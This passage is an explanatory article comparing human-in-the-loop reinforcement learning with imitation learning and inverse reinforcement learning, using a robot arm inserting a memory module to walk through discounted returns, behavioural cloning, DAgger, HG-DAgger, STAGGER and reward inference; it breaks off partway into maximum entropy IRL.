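# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning compared with imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning

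## The learning problem and when human knowledge enters it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. People can supply knowledge before the agent trains, usually as recordings of somebody doing the task, and imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning work mostly from these recordings. People can also score, advise and correct the agent while it trains, which is the approach of human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning (HIL-RL). The choice of method affects how much work the person does, how good the agent can become and what damage it may do while training.

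A robot arm learning to push a memory module into its slot on a computer's motherboard can illustrate all of this. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained an arm to do this in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. The arm begins each attempt with the module in its gripper. It has to line the module up with the narrow openings at both ends of the slot and then press down. Slightly too much force tilts the module in the gripper, and too little leaves it half in. The attempt succeeds when the module is all the way in but the slot's locking mechanism has not engaged, which makes it easy to take the module out and start again. Other groups have since adopted the task. *Event2Reward* (2026) describes a version with a tolerance of about 2 mm and at most 400 steps per attempt, and *PAKT* (2026) lists frequent partial insertions among the task's difficulties.

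### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

At each step the agent observes a *state*, which for the arm consists of camera images and readings from its own sensors. It then takes an *action*, such as a small movement of the gripper. It chooses the action according to its *policy*, π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Each action leads to a new state and a *reward*, which is a single number. Luo and colleagues compute the reward with a classifier trained beforehand on examples of success and failure. The classifier gives a positive reward when the module is in place and zero otherwise.

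The agent learns to maximise the *discounted return*, which is the sum of all rewards from the current step onward, with later rewards counting for less. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, write the return from step t as

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

where R is the reward at each later step and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The next reward counts in full, the one after it counts γ times as much, the one after that γ² times, and so on. With γ near 0, only the immediate reward matters; with γ near 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. Suppose that γ is 0.99 and that the arm earns a reward of 1 for seating the module. If it succeeds on its 50th action, its return from the start of the attempt is 0.99 to the power 49, or about 0.61. If it needs 100 actions, the return is about 0.37.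 Nobody wrote speed into the reward, yet the faster insertion has the higher return.

A *value function* estimates the return. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy, and the action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if it takes action a first and then follows the policy. An agent with accurate action values for the best policy can choose the action with the highest value. Value functions matter most when the reward comes only at the end, as it does for the memory module. Many algorithms learn them by moving the old estimate V(S<sub>t</sub>) towards R<sub>t+1</sub> + γV(S<sub>t+1</sub>), the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The value of the last state before a successful insertion rises first, then that of the state before it, and over many attempts the increase spreads back to the starting state.

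The arm can't start learning until it has succeeded at least once, and to succeed it has to try movements that do not yet look promising, which is called *exploration*. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple method in which the agent takes a random action with some small probability and the best-rated action the rest of the time. Random movements will hardly ever seat a module with 2 mm to spare, so almost every early attempt ends with a return of zero, and the algorithm can't tell good movements from bad ones. Luo and colleagues note that the number of samples an agent needs grows with the range of states and actions and with the length of the task, until training on a physical robot becomes impractical. This is the main reason to involve a person.

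Whether an algorithm can learn from a person's actions depends on whether it is on-policy or off-policy. An *on-policy* algorithm learns only from data that the current policy has just produced. An *off-policy* algorithm can also learn from a replay buffer, a store of older experience that can include steps taken by another controller, such as a person. *CueLearner* (2025) treats off-policy learning as what lets a human teacher steer the agent towards useful experience, by demonstrating at the outset or by suggesting actions in particular states. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), on-policy training is usually more stable and off-policy training learns more from the same data.

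### What people decide before any training

Every reinforcement learning system contains some human knowledge, because someone has to choose what the agent observes, which actions it can take and what earns a reward. In their survey *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that all three choices critically affect how fast the agent learns, how well it finally performs and which policy it ends up with. In their example, a badly specified reward could keep a forestry robot from learning even basic navigation.

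The memory module task includes milder examples. Luo and colleagues express the arm's position relative to where the gripper started the attempt, and they randomize that starting point so that the policy still works if the slot moves. They also give no reward for a half-inserted module, because they consider intermediate rewards, such as one for getting closer, slow to design and specific to each task.

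Retzlaff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is fundamentally human-in-the-loop, even when the finished agent works alone. That seems right as a description of how people build these systems, but it is too broad to be very useful as a definition because it covers every reinforcement learning system. The term can only distinguish some systems from others if it requires a person to keep contributing after training begins.

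### What the person supplies and what the agent learns

Imitation learning needs no reward. The person supplies demonstrations, normally a sequence of states and the action the demonstrator took in each, and the agent learns a policy from them. The simplest form is behavioural cloning, which uses ordinary supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. Zhang and colleagues point out that the agent can do this without interacting with its environment.

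Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can start from the same recordings. It learns a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour scores best, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on that reward. Zhang and colleagues class IRL as a branch of imitation learning, which is reasonable if one considers only the person's job of providing demonstrations. IRL is still worth distinguishing from behavioural cloning because a reward function lets the agent practise, which it can't do with only a list of actions to copy.

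In HIL-RL, the person gives input while the agent trains, and the agent learns from it. The input may be a score, a choice between two attempts, a suggested action or a takeover of the controls. Data from a takeover usually trains the policy directly. Scores and comparisons often train a reward model, a learned function that predicts the person's judgements, and the policy then trains on the model's output. So HIL-RL can produce a policy alone or both a policy and a reward function.

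For the memory module, the person's part looks like this:

- In imitation learning, the person steers the arm through a number of insertions, and the policy copies the movements.
- In IRL, the person steers the arm through the same insertions, and the algorithm works out a reward that would explain them before it trains the arm to earn that reward.
- In HIL-RL, the person watches the arm practise and scores its attempts, suggests a movement or takes the controls when it gets stuck.

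### Timing and use are separate questions

Researchers usually distinguish these methods by when the person contributes, with demonstrations coming before training and HIL-RL input coming during it. Retzlaff and colleagues define HIL-RL as learning in which "human input is integrated during the agent's learning process", so that the agent improves through repeated updates. Kaufmann and colleagues exclude imitation learning and pure IRL from their survey on similar grounds. They say demonstrations are "usually not provided interactively and online", and that the need for near-optimal ones limits where the methods apply and how well the agent can finally perform.

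A person can also give demonstrations in the middle of training, and researchers disagree on where HIL-RL begins. Retzlaff and colleagues list demonstrations among the things a person can provide during the learning phase, and they describe interactive learning as involving people before training, during it or after deployment. *CueLearner* counts initial demonstrations as one of the human inputs to HIL-RL. The definition that requires human input during training is narrower and clearer, but it is a convention.

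A more serious problem with sorting by timing alone is that it conflates when the input arrives with what the algorithm does with it, and these can vary independently. In HG-DAgger, a form of interactive imitation learning, a person watches the robot and takes control when it is doing badly. Luo and colleagues note that the operator of their own system, HIL-SERL, does much the same thing, but that the two systems learn differently from the resulting data. HG-DAgger trains on it by supervised learning, as behavioural cloning would, while HIL-SERL uses reinforcement learning.

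Interventions can also provide evidence about the reward. Kaufmann and colleagues describe work by Losey and colleagues (2022) in which a person physically pushes a robot onto a better path and the algorithm infers a reward model from the push. They also describe an experiment by Abramson and colleagues (2022), who asked people to step in when an agent failed, then used the data both for behavioural cloning and to train a reward model. In recent robotics work, *BEE* (2026) describes human-in-the-loop methods as differing mainly in when the person takes over and how the algorithm reuses the data. *UniIntervene++* (2026) similarly distinguishes how an intervention affects where the robot gathers data from how it affects what the robot learns from those data.

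The table below sorts methods by the two questions. "Between rounds" means that the agent completes a batch of attempts, a person labels or judges them, and training resumes. That column includes DAgger, in which the demonstrator gives the right action for states that the learner itself reached, and preference comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two attempts. In the bottom row, the reward comes from elsewhere, such as a success classifier, and the agent uses the person's actions as experience to learn how to earn more of it. SERL, the predecessor of HIL-SERL, takes these actions only from demonstrations.

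| What the algorithm does with the input | Before training | Between rounds | During training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the actions | Behavioural cloning | DAgger | HG-DAgger |
| Infer a reward | IRL from recorded demonstrations | Preference comparisons | Physical corrections |
| Optimise a reward from another source | SERL | – | HIL-SERL |

The combination in the empty cell is possible. For example, a team could stop training overnight, record demonstrations of whatever the arm kept getting wrong, and add them to the replay buffer in the morning. The columns also overlap. The basic algorithm that Kaufmann and colleagues give for learning from comparisons is in the middle column because it alternates between reward learning and policy training, but they add that the person's answers can arrive while the agent continues.

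The table is better read as sorting human inputs than whole systems, since a single system often draws on several cells. HIL-SERL is listed under takeovers, but its operators also record 20 to 30 demonstrations before training starts. Before that, they steer the robot through the task to collect roughly 200 data points of success and 1,000 of failure for the reward classifier, so the system also learns a reward from human examples. Liu (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately returns to the first column, which shows that the field is not moving steadily from left to right. Liu argues that constant supervision tires people and costs money, and so limits how long and at what scale a robot can train. The proposed system, AutoSERL, aims to get the benefit of corrections without a person in the loop.

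If an arm trained with HIL-SERL seats the module more often than one trained by behavioural cloning, the result alone does not show which difference between the methods was responsible. They differ both in when the person contributed and in what the algorithm did with the contribution. Comparing HG-DAgger with HIL-SERL comes closer to isolating the use of the data, because in both a person takes over during training. Comparing SERL with HIL-SERL comes closer to isolating the timing, because both optimise a reward and start from demonstrations, but only HIL-SERL adds corrections during training.

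## Imitation learning, from recorded demonstrations to live correction

Behavioural cloning requires few resources and often works well, but the recordings cover only the situations the demonstrator got into, and a learner that makes mistakes will get into others. DAgger and HG-DAgger deal with this by bringing the demonstrator back during training.

### Behavioural cloning step by step

Suppose an operator records 50 insertions of the memory module. Researchers call the number of steps in an attempt the *horizon*, written T.

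An engineer then chooses a set of candidate policies, which usually means a neural network with a fixed layout and adjustable weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's output in each recorded state is close to the operator's action. A loss function defines "close". Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, compare two of them. The zero-one loss counts the recorded steps at which the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's. The log loss is more common in practice and suits a policy that outputs probabilities:

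$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{1}{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}$$

Here n is the number of demonstrations, and the sum runs over every step of each demonstration. A step adds about 0.1 to the loss if the policy gave the operator's action a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gave that action a probability of 0.01. Developers of language models use the same loss for supervised fine-tuning.

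After training, the policy controls the arm without the operator. It maps each image to a movement, and that movement affects the next image. The policy therefore encounters states that result from its own actions, while the recordings contain states that resulted from the operator's actions. This difference is called distribution shift, and it violates the usual assumption in supervised learning that the examples a model meets in use come from the same source as its training examples.

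### ALVINN and the missing recoveries

Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a small neural network that steered a modified Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. He trained this first version on 1,200 computer-generated road images, and it followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. He hoped to train it next on examples from a human driver, but he expected that accurate driving alone would not be enough, because the network also needed examples of returning to the centre of the road after a mistake.

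*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes Pomerleau's next version, in which a person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for five minutes while the network learned to match the driver's steering to the camera image. A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the data contained no examples of a van drifting towards the edge. Pomerleau's software created them by shifting each camera image by up to 1.25 metres and rotating it by up to 6 degrees, which produced 14 extra images in which the van appeared out of position. A simple steering model then calculated the direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for.

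This worked because Pomerleau knew the camera's position relative to the ground and could calculate the correction. But no simple formula gives the right movement for a memory module that has tilted in the gripper and jammed halfway into its slot, so somebody has to demonstrate it.

Another of Pomerleau's networks learned to drive on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right. It drove well on the outward trip but swerved from side to side on the way back. Pomerleau found that the network had only weak detectors for the road itself and was steering mainly by the ditch, which was now on the left. More recordings of the outward trip would not have helped, since the ditch was a good guide in all of them.

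### Why errors can compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage from such errors can grow with the square of the horizon. To see why, suppose that each step of an attempt has a cost between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the total cost that policy π can expect over T steps. Let ε be the probability that the cloned policy disagrees with the demonstrator at a given step, averaged over the states that the *demonstrator* visits. The argument then goes as follows:

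- While the policy has matched every action so far, it is in a state that the demonstrator could have reached, so the error rate ε still applies.
- The probability of at least one disagreement in T steps is at most the sum of the probabilities for the separate steps, which is Tε.
- After the first disagreement, the policy may be somewhere the recordings never covered. In the worst case it pays the full cost at every step, which comes to at most T.
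- The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε times T.

Writing π* for the demonstrator's policy, this gives

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

With an error rate of 0.01 and a horizon of 100, the extra cost is at most 100² × 0.01 = 100. A 100-step attempt can't have a total cost above 100 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing, even though the policy agrees with the demonstrator 99% of the time.

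With the same numbers, a policy whose errors had no consequences for later steps would make one mistake per attempt on average. If the first error instead made every later step a mistake too, the expected number of mistakes would be the sum of 1 − 0.99<sup>t</sup> over the 100 steps, or about 37. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an intermediate case from Kääriäinen, in which a learner predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. During training it always sees the correct previous item, but at test time it sees its own prediction. Their formula for the expected number of mistakes gives about 29 here.

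The quadratic growth is easier to see with a smaller error rate. If ε is 0.001 and the learner cannot recover from its first error, the expected cost is 4.9 over 100 steps and 18.8, nearly four times as much, over 200 steps.

The bound assumes that the error rate holds for new states from the demonstrator's attempts, so a low error rate on the training recordings is not enough. It also assumes that each action is simply right or wrong. The bound allows for the worst possible behaviour after the first error, although many real mistakes are harmless or correct themselves. Ross and colleagues point out that the bound is still tight, because the extra cost does grow this fast in some tasks.

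### When a longer task is no harder to clone

The bound is stated in terms of ε but doesn't specify how many demonstrations are needed to reach a given ε. Researchers used to estimate that separately and then multiply the result by T². Foster and colleagues show that this approach can be far too pessimistic when cloning uses the log loss.

They look directly at the probability that the policy and the demonstrator disagree *anywhere* in an attempt. Suppose that a candidate policy does so in one attempt out of ten. The chance that it nevertheless matches all of 50 demonstrations is 0.9 to the power 50, or about 0.5%. So 50 demonstrations will almost certainly expose it, whether an attempt lasts 100 steps or 10,000. For a deterministic demonstrator, one who always takes the same action in the same state, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the cloned policy's expected reward falls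 short of the demonstrator's by at most

$$8R \cdot \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where R is the largest total reward that an attempt can earn and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The horizon does not appear. If the only reward is 1 for seating the module, then R is 1 and a longer task needs no more demonstrations. If each step can earn up to 1, then R equals T, and the shortfall grows in proportion to the horizon instead of its square.

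This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result, since a policy with error rate ε can still lose T²ε. But when Foster and colleagues' conditions hold, longer demonstrations also give more chances to rule out a bad candidate policy, so the remaining errors are either rarer or concentrated in a few attempts.

The conditions are fairly demanding. The set of candidate policies must contain the demonstrator's own policy, a condition called *realizability*. The complexity of that set must not grow with the horizon, which is usually true if a single network handles every step. If the demonstrator acts partly at random and every step carries a reward, the quadratic dependence on the horizon returns in the worst case, and asking the demonstrator questions during training does not remove it.

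In their experiments, the horizon made little difference for a simulated walking figure or for the Atari game BeamRider. It mattered in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, where they found that longer sequences needed a more complex policy. The demonstrators were all neural networks, and each imitator had the same architecture as its demonstrator, so realizability held by design.

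A human operator is unlikely to meet these conditions. People do not always do the same thing in the same situation, and Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, note that a human expert has many sources of information that the learner lacks. If an operator reacts to something outside the camera's view, no network trained on the camera images can reproduce that policy. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that, under one common measure of this mismatch, the horizon again multiplies the leftover error. The original worry about compounding therefore seems most justified when the demonstrator is a person.

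### Continuous actions

A robot arm's movements vary continuously, so a learner will almost never match the operator's exactly. If the operator moves the arm 1.30 mm and the learner moves it 1.31 mm, the zero-one count records an error. The learner is then wrong at every step, and ε equals 1. The log-loss result fails for a similar reason, because it relies on a measure of error that no learner can make small when a deterministic expert chooses from a continuous range.

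Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, study systems in which the effect of a small push dies away exponentially fast, whether the expert is in control or nobody is. Although this stability should make cloning easy, they prove that for some tasks in such systems, any smooth, deterministic learner's errors in use exceed its errors on the demonstrator's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon.

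The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it faces. A learner that did nothing would be safe in both systems but would not imitate either expert. A learner that imitates well destabilises one of them, and in that system small errors compound. For example, a deviation of 0.01 mm that grows by 5% per step reaches 1.3 mm after 100 steps, still within the memory module's 2 mm tolerance, but 173 mm after 200 steps.

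No algorithm that learns only from the recordings can escape this by training in a cleverer way. That includes inverse reinforcement learning and generative adversarial imitation, if the learner has no chance to practise in the environment. What can help is a different kind of policy or different data:

- With *action chunking*, the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them all out before it looks at the state again.
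- A *diffusion policy* produces an action by starting from random noise and refining it, so its randomness can vary from state to state.
- Demonstrations that spread widely enough around the usual path let even simple cloning avoid the problem, provided that the expert's own control is stable. Pomerleau's shifted images are in the same spirit.

Simchowitz and colleagues simulated one of their hard systems. Plain cloning suffered badly from compounding errors, a diffusion policy did better, and executing actions in chunks of four or eight improved it further. Taking random actions, or none at all, eventually beat every learned policy, because the system was stable when left alone and the errors from these two baselines never built up.

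These constructions are worst cases and don't predict how ordinary robots will perform. The walking figure that Foster and colleagues tested also has continuous actions, and cloning it got no harder as the horizon grew. But Simchowitz and colleagues also show that if the system may be unstable, no method that relies on recordings alone can rule out exponential growth in error, so some further contact with the expert or the environment is necessary.

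### DAgger: labelling the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed to fix the training data. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the algorithm clones a first policy from the recordings.
2. The learner carries out a batch of attempts with its current policy.
3. For each state that the learner reached, the expert supplies the action that the expert would have taken there.
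4. The algorithm adds these labelled states to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole pool.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and at the end the engineer keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

If the arm keeps jamming the module at an angle, the data starts to include jammed modules and the movements that free them. In one variant, the expert's action replaces the learner's at random time steps during step 2, with a probability that falls from round to round. This keeps a poor early policy from filling the dataset with states that a better policy would never visit.

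The guarantee for DAgger depends on how much harm a single mistake does. Let u be the largest increase in total cost that can result if the learner takes one wrong action and the expert then handles the rest of the attempt. Now imagine that the learner starts each attempt and the expert takes over after some number of steps. Moving the handover one step later gives the learner one more action to choose. With probability ε the learner chooses differently from the expert, and this costs at most u. Moving the handover from the very start to the very end takes T such shifts, so the total extra cost is at most uTε. The error rate now refers to the states that the *learner* visits, and DAgger's training data come from those states. With enough rounds of training, roughly in proportion to uT, one of the policies satisfies

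$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

where ε<sub>N</sub> is the error rate of the best single policy on the states from all N rounds, and the last term does not grow with T.

In the earlier example, with an error rate of 0.01 and a horizon of 100, the main term is 1 if u is 1 and 5 if u is 5, compared with 100 for cloning. If u is 100, because a single mistake can ruin the whole attempt, DAgger's bound is no better than cloning's.

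Researchers call a small u *recoverability*. Ross and colleagues explain that u stays small if the expert can get back, within a few steps, to roughly where the expert would have been without the mistake. This is possible when a car has drifted half a metre, or when a memory module is tilted but the operator can pull it out and start again. DAgger can't show the learner how to correct an error such as driving off a cliff, because no correction exists.

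The comparison between 5 and 100 also overstates DAgger's advantage somewhat, because the two error rates are different quantities. The learner's states are more varied than the demonstrator's, and a policy may fit them less well. If ε<sub>N</sub> were 0.05 and u were 5, the main term would be 25.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game with a track that floats in space. A person supplied the steering, and each round added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images. Cloning did not improve with more laps, because the person's laps were all much alike and none showed how to recover. After 15 rounds, DAgger had produced a policy that never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy had no examples of standing against one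 and often got stuck there. The DAgger policies eventually learned to get free, and the better ones covered about 3,000 of a possible 4,200 to 4,300 units of distance per stage.

### HG-DAgger: letting the person decide when to take over

DAgger is awkward for a human teacher. In its simplest form, the person turns a steering wheel while the learner drives, but this has no effect on the car. Kelly and colleagues argue that people control a vehicle well only when they can feel how it responds. If the algorithm instead switches control at random between the person and the learner, the car seems to lag behind the wheel, and drivers may change their behaviour or overcorrect. The labels then no longer reflect how the person would normally drive. Letting a partly trained policy drive is also dangerous.

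In HG-DAgger, where HG stands for "human-gated", the person decides who is in control. Training starts from a cloned policy. The learner drives while the person watches, and when the person judges that the car has entered an unsafe region, the person takes over, steers it back to safety without interference, and returns control. Kelly and colleagues describe the combined controller as a switch that the person operates:

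$$\text{action} = \begin{cases} \pi_H(x) & \text{if the person considers the state unsafe} \\ \pi_N(o) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$ The person's policy π<sub>H</sub> acts on the full state x, while the learner's policy π<sub>N</sub> has only its own observation o. The dataset grows only during takeovers. At the end of each round, the algorithm retrains the policy on the original demonstrations and all the takeovers so far.

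Kelly and colleagues compared the methods on a two-lane road where the car had to weave between stationary cars. Every policy began with behavioral cloning on the same 10,000 labels, then trained on up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, when the learner was in control more of the time. The researchers suspect that the driver's labels had got worse.

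They also trained a separate set of policies on a real car with simulated obstacles, and tested each one on five obstacle layouts:

| Method | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

These counts are too small to show a difference in performance between DAgger and HG-DAgger, and Kelly and colleagues present them only as a sign that their method deserves further real-world testing.

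A person who takes the wheel shows the learner what to do, and the timing of the takeover also helps identify where the learner's policy is unreliable. The learner was a group of neural networks, and the researchers measured its "doubt" by how much the networks' outputs differed. They set a threshold equal to the average doubt at the moment of takeover, using the last quarter of the takeovers. In simulation, the final policy's collision rate was about 12 times as high when it started from states above the threshold as from states below it. The method depends on the person noticing danger in time, and Kelly and colleagues say that it does not suit tasks where people can't react quickly enough.

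In both DAgger and HG-DAgger, a person responds to what the agent does during training, but neither algorithm has a reward, a return or a value function. Human input during training therefore does not require reinforcement learning, which is also why HG-DAgger is a useful baseline for HIL-SERL.

### What a live label is worth

Interaction takes up the expert's time, and whether it is worthwhile depends partly on how that time is counted. Foster and colleagues count whole attempts that the expert demonstrates or labels. They prove that, by this count, no interactive algorithm can beat log-loss cloning in general, assuming realizability and a single policy shared across all steps. They also construct tasks where interaction helps a great deal. In one, the expert's first move is very hard to imitate, but mistakes are easy to correct on the second move.

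Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count individual states instead. In their algorithm, STAGGER, the learner makes an attempt, the algorithm picks one state from it at random, and the expert labels only that state. The policy is then updated before the next attempt, so each label can influence where the following one comes from. For N labels, they prove that the shortfall is at most on the order of

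$$\frac{uT \log B}{N}$$

where B is the number of candidate policies and u is again the cost of one mistake that the expert then corrects. Suppose that a live label costs C times as much as one step of a recorded demonstration. Spending the same budget on recordings gives cloning a bound on the order of RT log B / (CN). STAGGER therefore has the better guarantee when C is well below R/u.

As with DAgger, the value of live labels depends on how recoverable mistakes are. If an attempt can earn a total reward of 100 and a mistake loses at most 5, then R/u is 20, and live labels are worth buying if they cost well under 20 times as much as recorded ones. If the total reward is 1 and a single mistake can lose all of it, R/u is 1 and the proof shows no advantage from interaction.

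Li and Zhang also ran STAGGER on four simulated walking and running tasks. It matched or beat cloning on several of them with half as many labels, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks.

The hybrid algorithm WARM-STAGGER combines recorded demonstrations with live labels. Purely interactive learning has a cold-start problem. For example, when an agent has to travel along the edge of a cliff, a beginner falls off almost at once, so the expert gets to label very few useful states. Cloning fails in a rest area away from the edge. The expert never enters it, so a cloned policy that strays there has no example of how to leave. WARM-STAGGER learns the cliff edge from recordings and needs only a few live labels for the rest area. In this example, it provably reaches the expert's level at a much lower total cost than either source alone. HG-DAgger and the usual form of DAgger also start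 from demonstrations.

It is less clear how far these results apply to human teachers. The experts in Li and Zhang's walking experiments were trained neural networks, which can label an isolated state instantly and never tire. Kelly and colleagues objected to DAgger on the grounds that people label badly when they are not in control. Li and Zhang accept that a short takeover may take less effort than labelling each of its states separately, but leave that case to future work. Their proof therefore supports live correction in general, but does not show that HG-DAgger's takeovers work better than cloning for the same amount of a person's time.

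### The demonstrator as a ceiling

The guarantees for cloning, DAgger and STAGGER ensure at most that the learner does about as well as its demonstrator. Li and Zhang list this among the limitations of their work, since the expert's performance limits the learned policy's.

The limit follows from the training objective, which is to minimise disagreement with the demonstrator. A policy that copies the demonstrator exactly, bad habits included, gets a perfect score. For example, the operator might take 100 movements to seat the memory module when 50 would do. The faster insertion would earn a higher discounted return, but the imitation learner never receives a return. If it happened to find the faster insertion, the loss would count each departure from the operator's movements as an error, and further training would push it back towards the slower one. More demonstrations or corrections from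 the same operator would only make it copy that operator more closely.

A learner can do better than its demonstrator if the demonstrator's mistakes are random. If an operator presses too hard in one out of ten otherwise identical situations, a policy that always takes the most common action will press correctly every time. This doesn't help with a mistake the operator makes habitually, because the mistake is then the most common action.

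The finished system can also outperform the demonstrator in ways it did not learn by imitation. ALVINN learned to steer from a person driving at about 4 miles per hour, then drove at up to 20, the van's top speed. The driver's speed did not limit ALVINN because it had copied only the steering.

A more general way for the learner to surpass the expert is for the expert to supply more than actions. Foster and colleagues discuss a family of interactive algorithms, including AggreVaTe, in which the learner also receives the expert's value for each available action, which is the expected return if the learner takes that action and the expert then takes over. With accurate values, the learner can pick the highest-valued action even where the expert would have chosen another. Foster and colleagues prove that in some constructed tasks the learner needs far fewer attempts with this feedback than with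 action labels, but only if the feedback covers the states that the learner itself visits.

However, these values contain information about the reward, so a learner that uses them is no longer purely imitating. They are also hard for people to provide. An operator can easily show how to free a jammed module, but would struggle to estimate the expected return of every other movement the arm could make.

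## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs only demonstrations from the person. It infers a reward from them and trains the agent on that reward, so the agent can in principle handle situations the demonstrations never covered and even outperform the demonstrator. Whether the agent does so depends on how much can be inferred about the reward from the demonstrations.

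### Many rewards explain the same behaviour

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) stated the problem for a demonstrator who behaves optimally. The learner observes the demonstrator's policy and must find a reward function under which no other policy earns a higher return.

Consider a memory module task with only three states. The arm starts with the module held above the slot. It can line the module up first, which seats it, or press at once, which jams it, and either way the attempt ends. The operator always lines it up. A reward function explains this behaviour if a seated module is worth at least as much as a jammed one, so all of these qualify:

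| Reward function | Held | Jammed | Seated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Damage only | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Both outcomes bad | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zero everywhere qualifies because every policy is then optimal, including the operator's.

The differences start to matter when the arm has a new option. Suppose an engineer puts a tray next to the slot, and leaving the module in the tray earns a reward of 0. An arm trained on "success only" still seats the module. One trained on "damage only" has no reason to prefer the slot to the tray, and one trained on "both outcomes bad" always uses the tray.

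Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by the widest margin, which a linear program can find. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, a seated module gets a reward of 1 and a jammed one gets −1. This method rules out a reward of zero everywhere, but it only breaks the tie between rewards that fit the operator's behaviour, and nothing in that behaviour shows that jamming the module is exactly as bad as seating it is good.

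### Matching features

A learner may not need the true reward if it only has to perform as well as the demonstrator. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, w · φ(s). In driving, the features φ might record which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit another car. The unknown weights w express how much each feature matters.

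The *feature expectations* of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it can expect to accumulate:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

The policy's expected return is then w · μ(π). If the learner's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the demonstrator's, their returns differ by at most ε for any weights of length 1 or less. The learner can therefore match the demonstrator's performance without knowing the weights.

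Abbeel and Ng's algorithm works like this:

1. Average the discounted features over the recordings to estimate the demonstrator's feature expectations.
2. Pick an arbitrary first policy and calculate its feature expectations.
3. Find the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
4. If that margin is no more than ε, stop.
5. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to train a new policy on those weights, add it to the list and return to step 3.

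When the algorithm stops, at least one policy on the list does nearly as well as the demonstrator, but which one depends on the true weights. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a designer inspect the policies and choose one. Alternatively, the agent can pick a policy at random at the start of each attempt, with probabilities that bring its average features close to the demonstrator's.

Abbeel and Ng tested the algorithm in a driving simulator in which the car went faster than the surrounding traffic. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, such as avoiding collisions and hitting as many cars as possible. The learned policies reproduced every style, though they could judge this only qualitatively because there was no true reward for scoring the policies.

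The inferred reward weights usually made sense. Collisions had a weight of −0.077 for the careful driver and 0.234 for the aggressive one. For a driver who stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, the weight on collisions was slightly positive, at 0.009, rather than zero. Ignoring cars in one's lane leads to much the same driving as a slight preference for hitting them, and the theory gives no guarantee about the weights.

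The number of demonstrations proven to be sufficient is far larger than the number the experiment needed. With the simulator's 15 features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a permitted loss of a tenth of the largest possible return, about 19,000 recordings are enough, by the formula, to be 95% sure of success. In the experiment, one two-minute recording was enough to imitate each style.

### Maximum entropy and the noisily rational demonstrator

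Real demonstrators are inconsistent, and no single reward may make everything they did optimal. Feature matching then requires a mixture of policies, and many mixtures can have the same average features. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose among them with the principle of maximum entropy. Of all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrator's features, they take the one that is otherwise as evenly spread as possible. When actions have predictable effects, the probability of a trajectory ζ is

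$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

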